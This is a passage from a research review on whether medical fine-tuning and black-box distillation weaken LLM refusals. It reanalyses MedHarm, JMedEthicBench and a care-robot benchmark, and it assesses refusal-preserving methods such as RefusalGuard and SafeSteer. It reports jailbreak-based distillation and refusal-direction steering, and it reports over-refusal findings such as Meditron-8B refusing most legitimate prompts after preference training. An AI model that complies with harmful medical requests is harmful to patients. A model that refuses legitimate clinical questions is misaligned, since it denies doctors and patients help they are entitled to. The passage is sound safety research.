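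Qi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the loss. The model may forget its safety training as its weights change, or training it purely to be helpful may upset the balance between helping and refusing. Both explanations require a model that has already learned to refuse, so neither would apply to a student that started from the LLaMA-3 base release.

Later experiments, including Budathoki and colleagues', confirm that instruct models can lose refusals without a teacher. *RefusalGuard* (2026) includes the closest test with medical data, benign fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MedQA. MedQA has correct options but no long explanations, so even this test is a poor match for training on a doctor's free-text answers.

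The size of the loss is much less consistent. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found only a modest decline after fine-tuning on ordinary benign data, and a moderation tool flagged examples in some datasets that earlier researchers had treated as harmless. The starting model also matters, as Guo and colleagues' contrasting results for Qwen and Llama showed. Medical training doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports consistent improvements for UltraMedical but declines for Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. These are finished models whose developers trained them differently, so the comparison can't show which part of the training mattered.

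If Jahan and Sun's student started from the instruct release, fine-tuning alone could plausibly have caused much of its 40-point rise, since that Llama model showed a 38.6-point increase after LoRA training. Testing this would have required another student trained on human answers to the same questions. Jahan and Sun report no such control, although the datasets they used include reference answers. No other controlled study seems to have compared a medical teacher's answers with human answers to the same questions.

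### An experiment that could separate the causes

A decisive experiment needs a teacher that has been shown to refuse harmful medical prompts. Researchers should test this before collecting any training data, using the same prompt format throughout, and have clinicians check the labels. An open-weight instruct model running without filters would be a good choice, because its refusals would have to come from its weights. The students would still receive only its text.

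The students should start from both the base and the instruct release of one model. Each release would then go through three separate training runs:

- **Teacher's answers:** the teacher's harmless answers to a fixed set of medical questions.
- **Human answers:** reference answers written by people to exactly the same questions.
- **Teacher's answers with refusals:** the teacher's harmless answers, plus its refusals of harmful requests that don't appear in the test.

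Human reference answers are often much shorter than a model's, so MedQA would be unsuitable on its own. MedMCQA is better because Hernández Cano and colleagues found about 160,000 training questions in it with explanations, and the teacher could write explanations of similar length. Researchers should also report each starting model's loss on the human answers and on the teacher's answers before training, because text that is less familiar to a model may change its weights more. Otherwise, a difference in writing style could look like an effect of the teacher's safety tuning.

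Raters would need four categories instead of just "safe" and "unsafe": refusals, harmless answers that address the request, off-topic or incoherent text, and unsafe answers. The tests should also measure accuracy on medical questions, since a student that has become incoherent may look safe.

| Explanation | Expected result for base students | Expected result for instruct students |
|---|---|---|
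| The teacher's text affects safety | Unsafe-answer rates differ between the teacher's and the human answers | The same difference appears |
| The student learns to answer | Unsafe answers rise on both sets of answers as off-topic text becomes rare | Little change on either set |
| Fine-tuning weakens refusals | Few refusals to lose | Refusals fall by similar amounts on both sets |

More than one explanation may be right, and the instruct students would show how much each contributes. If U₀ is the starting model's unsafe-answer rate, and U_human and U_teacher are the rates after training on each set of answers, then

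U_teacher − U₀ = (U_human − U₀) + (U_teacher − U_human)

The first bracket is the effect of fine-tuning on human medical answers, and the second is the extra effect of using the teacher's answers instead. Suppose the rates were 10% before fine-tuning, 30% after fine-tuning on human answers and 35% after fine-tuning on the teacher's. Fine-tuning itself would account for 20 points of the 25-point increase, and the teacher's answers for the other 5. A negative second bracket would mean that the teacher's answers weakened safety less than human ones did, perhaps because the student had picked up some of the teacher's caution.

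Training some students with refusals would show whether a student can learn to refuse from its teacher's text. The base students would give the clearest evidence, because they would rarely refuse before training. To make the comparison fair, the students trained without refusals should receive the same number of extra harmless examples. An improvement wouldn't identify what caused the problem, because adding refusals would probably help in any case.

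Fifty prompts would be too few. With 500 distinct requests, the margin of error for the difference between two students would be about six percentage points at most, and smaller if both tended to fail on the same prompts. Each combination would also need several training runs, since results can vary widely from run to run. Five runs for each of the six combinations would produce 30 students. Jahan and Sun report 16 hours of training for theirs, so training all 30 would take 480 hours on a single A100, which most university groups could afford.

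Researchers could run one part of the experiment without training, by giving the LLaMA-3 8B base model a harmless medical question and answer as an example before each of the original 50 prompts, with no safety instructions. The example would show the model the question-and-answer format. If its unsafe-answer rate rose from 46% to near 86%, learning to answer questions would be enough to explain most of the change in the student.

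## How released medical models compare with the models they were built from

Nobody has run that experiment, so the nearest evidence comes from medical models that anyone can download. Developers often train these models on a stronger model's answers, which makes the models black-box students of a kind. In 2026, three research teams tested some of them alongside general models. This evidence is indirect because the teams had no control over how the models were trained. It is also inconsistent, since UltraMedical, a family of models from Tsinghua University, looked safer than the models it was built from in one test and far less safe in another.

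### Who wrote the training answers

In *UltraMedical*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used almost the same procedure as the hospital supplier. They collected about 410,000 medical questions and instructions, roughly half of them multiple-choice, and had GPT-4 Turbo answer them. They checked its multiple-choice answers against the answer keys and removed the wrong ones. For fine-tuning, they added about 190,000 general examples to preserve the model's ability to follow ordinary instructions.

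The developers then trained the model on preference data, using GPT-4's rankings of answers from several models. The general part of this data included a safety dataset called UltraSafety. The medical part probably taught the model little about refusing, since the instructions for the experts who reviewed a sample of it say that answers being safe and ethical is "generally always the case".

The developers of Aloe, another family of medical models, deliberately collected refusals. According to *Aloe* (2024), they sent an early version of their model harmful prompts and used Llama Guard 2 to find its unsafe answers. They paired those answers with refusals generated by GPT-4 Turbo and trained the model to prefer the refusals. They also mixed in ordinary preference data so that it wouldn't refuse too often. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025), on a later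 generation, again attributes a reduction in harmful answers to alignment training that needed fairly few resources.

The table lists the origins of seven model families. Its entries for several of the starting models are based on the testers' papers, including *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, which introduced the MedHarm benchmark. "Not checked" doesn't mean the developer withheld the information.

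| Model family | Starting model | Source of training answers | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical | Llama 3 or 3.1; accounts conflict on base or instruct | GPT-4 Turbo for fine-tuning | Some safety preference data, apparently not in every release |
| Aloe-Beta | Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5; base releases, according to MedHarm | Not checked | Yes; the first Aloe used GPT-4 Turbo's refusals |
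| OpenBioLLM | Llama 3 | Not checked | Not checked |
| Med42 | Llama 3 | Not checked | Not checked |
| II-Medical | Qwen3 | Not checked | Not checked |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| MedGemma | Gemma 3 | Not checked | Not checked |

It is unclear whether UltraMedical had any refusals to lose, because its documentation conflicts on whether it was built from a base or an instruct model. In their main text, Zhang and colleagues write that they fine-tuned Llama 3 base models, but their training appendix refers to "instructed models". The sources also conflict for the later version that MedHarm tested. The model card, Tsinghua C3I Lab's *Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical*, lists the foundation as Llama-3.1-8B, which is Meta's name for the base release. But the metadata in a mirrored copy, Tsinghua C3I Lab's *UltraMedical*, lists the instruct release.

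The earlier Llama 3 version may have had no safety training from its developers. Tsinghua C3I Lab's model card mentions only fine-tuning on the medical data. The model's scores on nine medical exams are identical to those that Zhang and colleagues report for a model trained on medical data alone, before any preference training. The card's advice on safe use covers hallucination but not harmful requests.

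### MedHarm and its two baselines

Medical safety tests of this kind go back at least to MedSafetyBench, which Han, Kumar and colleagues published in 2024. It consists of single requests in English that conflict with the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The 2026 tests use more detailed scenarios, longer conversations or a different task.

MedHarm contains 1,100 requests, with 110 in each of ten categories, such as covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and illicit drug use. Language models drafted the requests, and people with medical backgrounds filtered and rewrote them. Some requests are direct, some use a fictional setting, and about 40% are framed as professional or forensic questions. A judge model classified an answer as unsafe if it contained any unsafe medical content, even if partial or hedged. The judge was GPT-5 according to the paper's main text, but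 GPT-5-mini according to its appendix. The appendix also reports that the judge's labels matched human labels on 91% of a sample of 200.

The team found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the requests and UltraMedical to 61.2%. They present this difference as the clearest example of fine-tuning making a model less safe, but an appendix gives the rate for the Llama-3.1-8B base release as 59.7%. The table compares three medical models with both the Instruct and base releases.

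| Medical model | Unsafe answers | Change from instruct release (1.6%) | Change from base release (59.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical | 61.2% | +59.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Aloe-Beta | 23.9% | +22.3 points | −35.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | +3.2 points | −54.9 points |

The team compared UltraMedical with the instruct release and Aloe with the base release, so they reported a severe loss of safety for UltraMedical and a large improvement for Aloe, which they called the exception. Swapping the baselines compares each model with the one it was built from. UltraMedical is then as safe as the base release, to within sampling error, and Aloe is much less safe than the instruct release.

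MedHarm's model list gives some support for the choice of baseline for Aloe, since it lists the base release as Aloe's starting point. But the list isn't very reliable. It classifies the Qwen version of Aloe as safety-aligned and the Llama version as only fine-tuned, although both belong to the same family. It lists the instruct release as UltraMedical's starting point, which agrees with the mirrored metadata but conflicts with the text of the model card.

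A developer choosing between medical models may care more about how safe each one is than about why. The instruct release is a fair comparison for that purpose, whatever model UltraMedical started from, because a hospital could download it instead of UltraMedical. It was far safer than UltraMedical on MedHarm's requests. UltraMedical's starting model does matter for any claim that medical training *caused* the difference.

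The base release's rate of 59.7% also gives some support to the view that Jahan and Sun's student started from a base release. Their starting model's rate was 46%, much closer to 59.7% than to 1.6%, although the two tests used different prompts, judges and versions of Llama.

The model in the last row suggests that medical fine-tuning doesn't have to destroy refusals. If its name is accurate, it started from the instruct release and lost only 3.2 points. The MedHarm team concludes that the fine-tuning objective matters as well as the data, but reports no experiment that separates the two. The developer may have used milder training or fewer examples. Answer length could also have affected the result, because shorter answers have less room for unsafe detail. The team allowed most models 512 tokens per answer but limited some fine-tuned models, which it doesn't name, to 128.

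Aloe's Qwen version gave unsafe answers to 22.6% of the requests, compared with 20.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model from the same family. This difference is within sampling error. The two versions of Aloe had similar rates, while the two general instruct models were 19 percentage points apart. Whether Aloe appears less safe therefore depends partly on which general model it is compared with.

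### Are medical models' unsafe answers more specific?

The MedHarm team also argues that medical fine-tuning can make unsafe answers more useful to someone who wants to cause harm. To measure this, the judge separately recorded answers that gave concrete guidance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave such answers to 1.5% of all requests and UltraMedical to 47.5%, but most of that increase is due to UltraMedical giving more unsafe answers overall.

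Dividing each model's rate of concrete answers by its overall unsafe rate gives a better measure of how specific its unsafe answers were.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers with concrete guidance | Concrete share of unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 18.6% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.9% | 31.7% | 81% |
| UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% | 78% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 61.8% | 53.5% | 87% |
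| Aloe-Beta (Llama 3.1) | 23.9% | 19.4% | 81% |

These figures show no consistent difference between general and medical models. UltraMedical's unsafe answers were slightly less likely to give concrete guidance than those of the two general models. Medical training may still make unsafe answers more accurate, and so more dangerous, but the judge's yes-or-no label for concrete guidance doesn't measure accuracy.

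Small differences in the paper also deserve caution because some of its figures are inconsistent. The main text gives the share of benign clinical questions wrongly blocked as 7.4% for Llama Guard 3 and 5.3% for ShieldGemma, while the appendix gives 6.4% and 1.3%. Such discrepancies could easily matter for a gap of two or three points, though they can't explain a gap of 60.

### Conversations that become harmful

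*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the fairest comparison of a medical model with its original, testing II-Medical-8B and II-Medical-32B-Preview against Qwen3 models of the same sizes. The hosting company Featherless also lists Qwen3-8B as the smaller model's starting point on its page *II-Medical-8B* (2025). Alibaba uses that name for its chat release and calls the base release Qwen3-8B-Base, so the original probably refused some harmful requests before the medical training. It is uncertain whether the same was true of UltraMedical's starting point.

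Liu and colleagues based their test on 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. Five language models wrote 3,350 questions in Japanese that would violate the guidelines, and the researchers kept the 1,935 that at least two of five other models refused to answer. They then automatically turned the questions into conversations that move gradually from acceptable requests to harmful ones. The final test has 2,345 three-turn conversations, which medical professionals reviewed.

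Two judge models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini, scored every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). Liu and colleagues averaged the two scores.

| Size | Qwen3 | II-Medical | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 5.60 | 4.50 | −1.10 |
| 32 billion parameters | 6.40 | 4.85 | −1.55 |

Many answers scored between 1 and 10, so the differences in score don't convert directly into rates of unsafe answers. They would correspond to about 12 and 17 more unsafe answers per hundred if every answer had scored either 10 or 1, but the medical models may have given more partly safe answers as well as more dangerous ones.

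Three people also scored 327 answers from the 22 models in the study. The judges' average differed from the human score by 1.51 points on a typical answer, about as much as the differences between II-Medical and Qwen3. Those differences can still be meaningful, because random errors would largely cancel out over the 7,035 answers each model gave. A consistent bias against II-Medical's style would be a bigger problem, and the check could easily miss it with only about 15 human-scored answers per model.

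The difference was larger for the 32-billion-parameter pair. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning caused a loss independent of model size. The comparisons support a loss at both sizes, but two pairs are too few to show whether larger models lose more. The 32B release is also labelled a preview and may have been trained differently from the 8B one.

II-Medical-8B also answered only 39.0% of the text-only questions on Japan's medical licensing exam correctly, and only 32.8% on an English exam. Featherless describes it as strong on medical question-answering benchmarks, so the low scores may come from the test's set-up. Liu and colleagues asked for answers in a structured format and limited them to 2,048 tokens, which a model that reasons at length might use up before it answers. They can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model lacked knowledge or failed to finish.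 If the format of the safety conversations also caused it to make errors, that could explain some of its low safety score.

The researchers repeated the safety test in English to see whether Japanese was responsible for the poor results. They counted a conversation as safe if all three answers scored above 2. None of the six medical models they tested did better in English.

| Medical model | Safe conversations, Japanese | Safe conversations, English |
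|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 36.1% | 15.4% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 13.5% | 9.5% |
| II-Medical-32B | 16.9% | 8.0% |
| II-Medical-8B | 14.7% | 8.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 34.8% | 16.1% |
| MedGemma-4B | 26.1% | 16.4% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from medical fine-tuning, not from the language. The results make Japanese an unlikely explanation for the low scores. But the English test included no general models, so it can't show how much fine-tuning contributed. Qwen3 might also have done worse in English.

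### Instructions to a care robot

Nakao and Takemoto tested a different kind of behaviour in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They gave 72 models control of a simulated robot in a patient's room and sent each one 270 harmful instructions in nine categories, including ignoring emergencies, tampering with equipment and exposing private records. Each model received a description of the room and a list of 11 robot skills, and had to either choose an action in JSON format or refuse.

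GPT-5.4 judged each response, counting it as a violation if it breached at least one of the American Medical Association's principles. The researchers checked 45 responses themselves and found the judgments broadly reasonable, but they didn't measure agreement. Violation rates ranged from 6.3% to 98.1% and averaged 54.4%.

The study compared 14 medical models with general counterparts. The medical models' rates were 3.4 percentage points lower on average, but only seven of the 14 had lower rates than their counterparts. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and compares the positive and negative ones, gave p = 0.451. The study therefore found no significant overall benefit or harm from medical fine-tuning.

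A comparison of only fourteen pairs can easily miss a moderate effect. If the change within each pair had a standard deviation of 15 points across pairs, an average change of less than about 9 points would usually not be statistically significant. Several medical models also came from the same developer or shared a Llama starting point, so the pairs weren't fully independent. An average near zero can also result from large changes in opposite directions. MedGemma's 4-billion-parameter version had a higher violation rate than its counterpart, while the 27-billion-parameter version had a lower rate than its own.

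Comparing each medical model with the model it was built from was still much better than comparing medical models with all the others. Nakao and Takemoto found that larger and newer open-weight models tended to have lower violation rates, and that the median rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. Medical models are usually open-weight and often built on models that are a generation or two old. In a simple comparison of group averages, some of the effects of size and age would look like effects of medical training.

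To check whether some models looked safe only because they refused everything, the researchers rewrote each harmful instruction as a harmless one. The models refused 11.9% of these on average, and their refusal rates showed no clear relation to their violation rates across all 72 models. The researchers also added a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 models with violation rates above 80%. The reminder lowered their average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%, and it raised MedGemma-4B's refusal rate on harmless instructions from 7.0% to 96.3%.

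### Why UltraMedical's results conflict

In the robot study, the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 versions of UltraMedical both had lower violation rates than their counterparts. In MedHarm, however, the Llama 3.1 version had an unsafe-answer rate almost 60 points higher than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. UltraMedical may have been unsafe in both tests, since a violation rate can be lower than a counterpart's and still be high.

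All 17 Llama-family models in the robot study had violation rates above 60%, with an average of 80.7%. That group probably includes UltraMedical and the other medical models built on Llama. The paper doesn't give rates for individual pairs, but if UltraMedical's rate was, for example, 65% and its counterpart's was 80%, UltraMedical would look 15 points safer in the robot study while being about as unsafe as it was in MedHarm. Whatever the exact rates, Llama's instruct models did much worse with the robot than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did in MedHarm.

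The tasks also differ, since MedHarm's questions call for an answer in ordinary text and the robot study requires a command in JSON. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that structured output may weaken refusals, which other researchers have found in similar settings. If refusals depend mostly on the first few words of an answer, as Qi and colleagues argue, a required format that starts with a bracket may displace those words. The instruct release refused many requests, so it could lose more refusals this way than UltraMedical, which refused far fewer.

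The instructions also differ. A question about poisoning someone covertly is plainly dangerous, but a command to adjust a device could be legitimate in another context. Models generally refused such commands less often than instructions to steal or destroy things. The task matters a lot. For example, Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B had an unsafe-answer rate of 22.6% in MedHarm but was among the models above 80% in the robot study.

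UltraMedical might also have violated less often because it was worse at controlling the robot. A model that produces an invalid command, or a long medical explanation with no command, may carry out fewer harmful instructions without refusing any. According to its model card, the Llama 3 version handles only single-turn conversations well, while the robot task can involve several steps. The test with harmless instructions doesn't show whether this was the cause, because the over-refusal rate counts explicit refusals and excludes partial or hesitant compliance. The share of harmless tasks that UltraMedical completed would be more informative.

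Both studies used judges from the GPT-5 series and applied strict criteria. MedHarm counted any unsafe medical content, and the robot study counted any breach of medical ethics. The criteria could account for some of the difference, since a privacy violation would count in the robot study without being medically dangerous, but they are unlikely to explain why Llama's instruct models went from refusing nearly everything to complying most of the time.

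MedHarm compares UltraMedical with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The robot study describes its comparison models as general-purpose counterparts, but the paper doesn't list the exact pairs. If the robot study used the instruct releases and UltraMedical started from the base releases, neither study measured the change that medical training caused. But both would still have compared the same kinds of models, so this uncertainty can't explain why their results point in opposite directions.

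UltraMedical's safety data does not convincingly explain its better result with the robot either. Both versions improved on their counterparts, yet the Llama 3 8B release seems to have had no preference training, though the robot study may have used a larger Llama 3 version with different training. If the Llama 3.1 release used the same safety data, the data did not prevent a 61.2% rate of unsafe answers in MedHarm.

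A small experiment could resolve much of the conflict by running the base release, the instruct release and UltraMedical through both tests and recording how many harmless tasks each model completed. If the instruct release's rate changed sharply between the tests and UltraMedical's didn't, the choice of comparison model would explain the conflict. If UltraMedical often failed at harmless tasks, its apparent safety with the robot would be weak evidence that it is safe.

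### What these comparisons can say about distillation

A medical model can be much less safe than a general instruct model of the same size, but this isn't inevitable. The medical models in MedHarm gave unsafe answers between 4.8% and 62.7% of the time. Liu and colleagues' II-Medical results are the best evidence that medical training itself can make a safety-tuned model less safe, because II-Medical has the clearest starting point.

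None of the three tests can isolate the effect of distillation, because none includes a matching student model trained on human answers. UltraMedical combines GPT-4 Turbo's medical answers with general conversations and preference data from several models. Training its Llama 3 version changed all the model's weights, which can damage safety tuning far more than LoRA does. A high rate of unsafe answers could come from any of these choices, or from starting with a base model that had never learned to refuse.

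UltraMedical's results hint that a teacher's refusals may not pass to its student, whichever release UltraMedical started from. Its teacher, GPT-4 Turbo, could produce refusals, since Aloe's developers used it to do so. UltraMedical was trained on hundreds of thousands of GPT-4 Turbo's medical answers and still gave unsafe answers to 61.2% of MedHarm's requests. If it started from the base release, those answers taught it almost nothing about refusing. If it started from the instruct release, its unsafe-answer rate rose by almost 60 points despite training on a more cautious model's answers.

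This is only a hint because nobody seems to have run GPT-4 Turbo on MedHarm, and Aloe's developers may have explicitly asked it to refuse. Aloe's lower rate of 23.9% fits the idea that a student model learns refusals when its training data contains them. But its developers also used different medical data and merged several models, so the refusals in the training data may not be the only cause of the lower rate.

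## Training methods that keep or restore refusals

One way to make a medical model safer is to train it on refusals, as Aloe's developers did. Other researchers try to preserve a model's refusals while it learns a new subject, or restore them afterwards. Most of these methods lower the rate of unsafe answers in their developers' own tests. Much less is known about their drawbacks in medicine, where a needless refusal can also hurt a patient.

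### A toxicology question

Suppose an emergency doctor asks how much paracetamol is toxic for a patient who weighs 50 kg. Someone planning an overdose could ask almost the same question. A model that refuses both of them does well on unsafe answers but fails the doctor. To detect over-refusal, testers need a separate set of legitimate requests:

over-refusal rate = legitimate requests refused / legitimate requests sent

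The result depends heavily on which requests testers choose. A model may help with everyday requests, such as recipes and cover letters, but still refuse a doctor's legitimate questions about poisons, overdoses and controlled drugs, so a medical test needs to include such questions. Testers also have to decide whether an answer that gives the toxic dose along with a warning counts as a refusal.

Medical accuracy needs a separate test because a method could preserve a model's refusals simply by preventing it from learning much from the medical data.

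### Adding refusals to the training data

The simplest remedy is to add harmful requests, each paired with a suitable response, to the medical training set. The response may be a plain refusal or a safe redirection, such as declining to describe a method of self-harm and offering sources of help. This method requires only the teacher's text, so the hospital supplier could use it in black-box distillation.

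Training a model on a teacher's responses to jailbreak prompts can also make it less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, sent about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini. They trained three instruct models on its responses with LoRA, then tested them on 3,150 other harmful prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts, but every student gave unsafe answers more often after training than before. The last column of the table comes from a follow-up in which the students trained only on short, simple refusals.

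| Student | Starting model | All of the teacher's responses | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's rise in unsafe answers in the main experiment was no larger than the variation between training runs. It gave fewer safe answers after training, but mostly because more of its answers were incoherent or irrelevant. The increases for Gemma and Qwen held up in repeated runs, where their rates of unsafe answers averaged 19.7% and 8.6%. Gemma's rate rose even in languages that aren't rare in training data, from 2.9% to 16.9% for Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese combined. Larger models from the same three developers also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

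Zhang and colleagues partly attribute this to the kind of responses o1-mini wrote. A judge model classified 57.2% of them as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" responses, which engage safely with a sensitive subject, such as controversial history or an unsafe role play. Training on simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they had been at the start and more than halved Gemma's loss of safety.

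The follow-up doesn't prove that boundary responses were the cause. Keeping only the simple refusals shrank the dataset by more than 40%, and the discarded data included nearly 10% of responses that the judge put in neither class. Some of those may have been worse than boundary responses. Training on a random sample of the same size would have shown how much of the improvement came from having less data.

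Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the students magnified small weaknesses in the teacher and forgot some of their earlier training. Accuracy on school-level maths problems did fall, by 5 to 8 points. But it fell about as much when the students trained on simple refusals, and two of those students became safer, so general forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

If refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens, as Qi and colleagues argue, then training on responses that start by discussing the subject teaches the student to start its answers to harmful prompts the same way. The student is trained only on the teacher's final text, not the reasoning before it, so it may learn to engage with dangerous subjects without learning how the teacher decides where to stop.

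This is awkward for medicine, because a good redirection often has to discuss the subject. Medical redirections may be less harmful, since Zhang and colleagues didn't use medical data and their examples of boundary responses are unlike advice to a patient in crisis. A cautious supplier could start each redirection with a clear refusal to give the dangerous information, then offer help. Zhang and colleagues trained only on responses to harmful prompts, but the supplier would also mix in ordinary medical answers, because a student trained without them could easily learn to refuse an emergency doctor's questions.

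Tang and Yen's student models also became less safe after plain fine-tuning on safety answers, but safer after preference training on the same dataset. This may be because preference training also steers a model away from the bad answers.

### Penalising changes to refusal during training

*RefusalGuard* works without any examples of refusals. Before training, its developers find a small set of directions in the starting model's activations that control whether it refuses. They then freeze the model's weights and train small added modules that edit its activations as it processes text. The loss includes a penalty for edits along the refusal directions:

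L = L_task + λ × average of ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

L_task is the ordinary loss on the medical answers, h is an activation before the edit, and h′ is the same activation after it. The matrix P keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions, so edits in other directions add nothing to the penalty. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The medical test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and MedQA, with ordinary LoRA training for comparison.

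| Result after training on MedQA | LoRA | RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA accuracy | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| Unsafe answers, AdvBench | 35.0% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe answers, DirectHarm4 | 33.0% | 5.2% |
| Unsafe answers, JailbreakBench | 38.0% | 4.5% |
| Answers rated at or near maximum harm, across the three tests | 39–43% | 24–27% |

Almost any clinical developer would accept a 1.7-point loss of accuracy to remove more than four fifths of the unsafe answers. But the last row is hard to reconcile with the others. The RefusalGuard model supposedly refused about 95% of the harmful prompts, yet about a quarter of its answers received a harm rating at or near the maximum, so at least a fifth must have counted as both refusals and extremely harmful. The paper doesn't explain the overlap. If the harm ratings are right, RefusalGuard still beat LoRA, but it removed only about a third to two fifths of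 the worst answers.

The comparison also changes two things at once, since LoRA alters weights and RefusalGuard alters activations. A separate test on the same Llama model better isolates the penalty's effect. Setting λ to 0 removes the penalty but keeps the modules, and the unsafe-answer rate was then 41%. It fell to 12% at λ = 0.1 and to 7%, about the same as before training, at λ = 0.5. The usefulness score fell from 0.781 to 0.772 and then to 0.749. This is good evidence that the penalty protects refusals, and that the strongest protection reduces usefulness more than the MedQA result suggests.

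None of these tests measured over-refusal. The penalty is meant to preserve the starting model's behavior, so if that model already refused the emergency doctor's question, the medical version may refuse it too.

### Learning from a steered copy

In *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026), the student's safety teacher is an altered copy of the student itself. The researchers extract the model's refusal direction d and add it to the copy's activations in one layer, at every token:

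h′ = h + d

The altered copy refuses nearly everything, including harmless requests. A student that imitated it fully would be useless, so the student imitates it only on 50 tokens closely linked to refusing.

To find these tokens, they sample several answers from the copy to each of 160 harmless prompts and compare the copy's token probabilities with the original model's. At each position, the tokens whose probability has risen most receive a vote, and the 50 tokens with the most votes form the set S. The first position alone yields words such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", while using the first five to seven positions adds words that explain a refusal, such as "illegal" and "harmful".

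The student then writes its own answers to 100 harmful prompts. At every position in those answers, training minimises

Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)], summed over the tokens v in S

where p is the student's probability for a token and q is the steered copy's. If the sum covered the whole vocabulary, it would be lowest when the two models agreed exactly. Over a small set of tokens, it is lowest when each p is q/e, or about 37% of the copy's probability. The loss therefore pulls the student towards refusing without asking it to match a copy that refuses everything.

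Li and colleagues tested four general instruct models on seven sets of harmful prompts. The average unsafe-answer rate fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.9% to 0.9% for Qwen3-4B. It fell less for the Llama models, from 5.3% to 4.1% for the 3-billion-parameter version and from 3.8% to 3.5% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Average scores on general knowledge, instruction following, maths and coding changed by less than one point for every model. By comparison, preference training on an equal mix of helpfulness and safety data raised Llama-3-8B's unsafe-answer rate to 15.8%.

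The choice of tokens was critical. When Li and colleagues collected them from the original Llama-3-8B's answers instead of the steered copy's, the set filled with line breaks. Training on it raised the model's unsafe-answer rate on JailbreakBench from 1% to 75%. A supplier who used this method would need to inspect the chosen tokens and test the trained model.

SafeSteer's effect on a medical student model is harder to predict, because the method depends on a model that already refuses, and all four models tested had intact refusals. A supplier who applied it before medical training might lose the benefit during that training. Applying it afterwards would mean steering a model whose refusals might already have weakened. Using the starting model's refusal direction might help, but Li and colleagues didn't test this. Their general benchmarks would reveal a student model that refused everything,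 but probably not one that refused only questions about toxic doses.

### Preference training on a finished assistant

Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, measured over-refusal in medicine and found that it can rise sharply. They used CARES, a set of more than 18,000 synthetic medical prompts split roughly equally among four grades, from harmless to highly harmful.

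In each training cycle, the assistant answers the prompts and a judge model labels every answer as accepting the request, responding with caution, or refusing. An answer to a harmless prompt earns full credit only if it accepts. For a mildly harmful prompt, caution and refusal both earn full credit. Caution earns half credit at the next level of harm, and only refusal earns credit at the highest. The safety score is the average credit.

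The researchers then train the assistant with LoRA in two steps. The first, known as KTO, needs only a good or bad label for each answer. The second, DPO, uses pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and another check by the judge removes pairs that don't fit their labels. From the two resulting versions, the researchers keep the one with the higher value of

0.6 × safety score + 0.4 × (1 − over-refusal rate)

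and start the next cycle from it.

The table shows the effect of one cycle on Meditron-8B. The model judged its own answers during training, and GPT-4o-mini graded the final test. Meditron-8B, which Nghiem and colleagues describe as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with further medical pretraining, is newer than Jahan and Sun's teacher. The last column shows calculated results for a hypothetical model that refuses every prompt, assuming exactly a quarter of the prompts are harmless.

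| Measure | Before training | After one cycle | A model that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Over-refusal rate | 17% | 79% | 100% |
| Weighted total | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

Nghiem and colleagues present the 42% rise in safety score as the largest improvement among their models. However, a model that refused everything would score nearly as well. Once over-refusal is included with the researchers' own weights, Meditron-8B was worse after the cycle than before it. The selection step didn't prevent this, because it compares the two new versions with each other and not with the model from the previous cycle. (The researchers do choose the best checkpoint overall once all the cycles are finished.)

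The 79% probably overstates how often the model was unhelpful, because the researchers count caution on a harmless prompt as a wrongful refusal. Even an answer that gave the doctor the toxic dose with a balanced warning could count as one. The rate of outright refusals alone would be more useful to a hospital.

Other models changed much less. Mistral-7B's safety score rose from 0.56 to 0.60, while its over-refusal rate rose from 17% to 23%. Llama-3.1-8B's safety score rose from 0.63 to 0.71. Over five cycles, the Llama models had the best balance between safety and helpfulness, and most of the gains came early.

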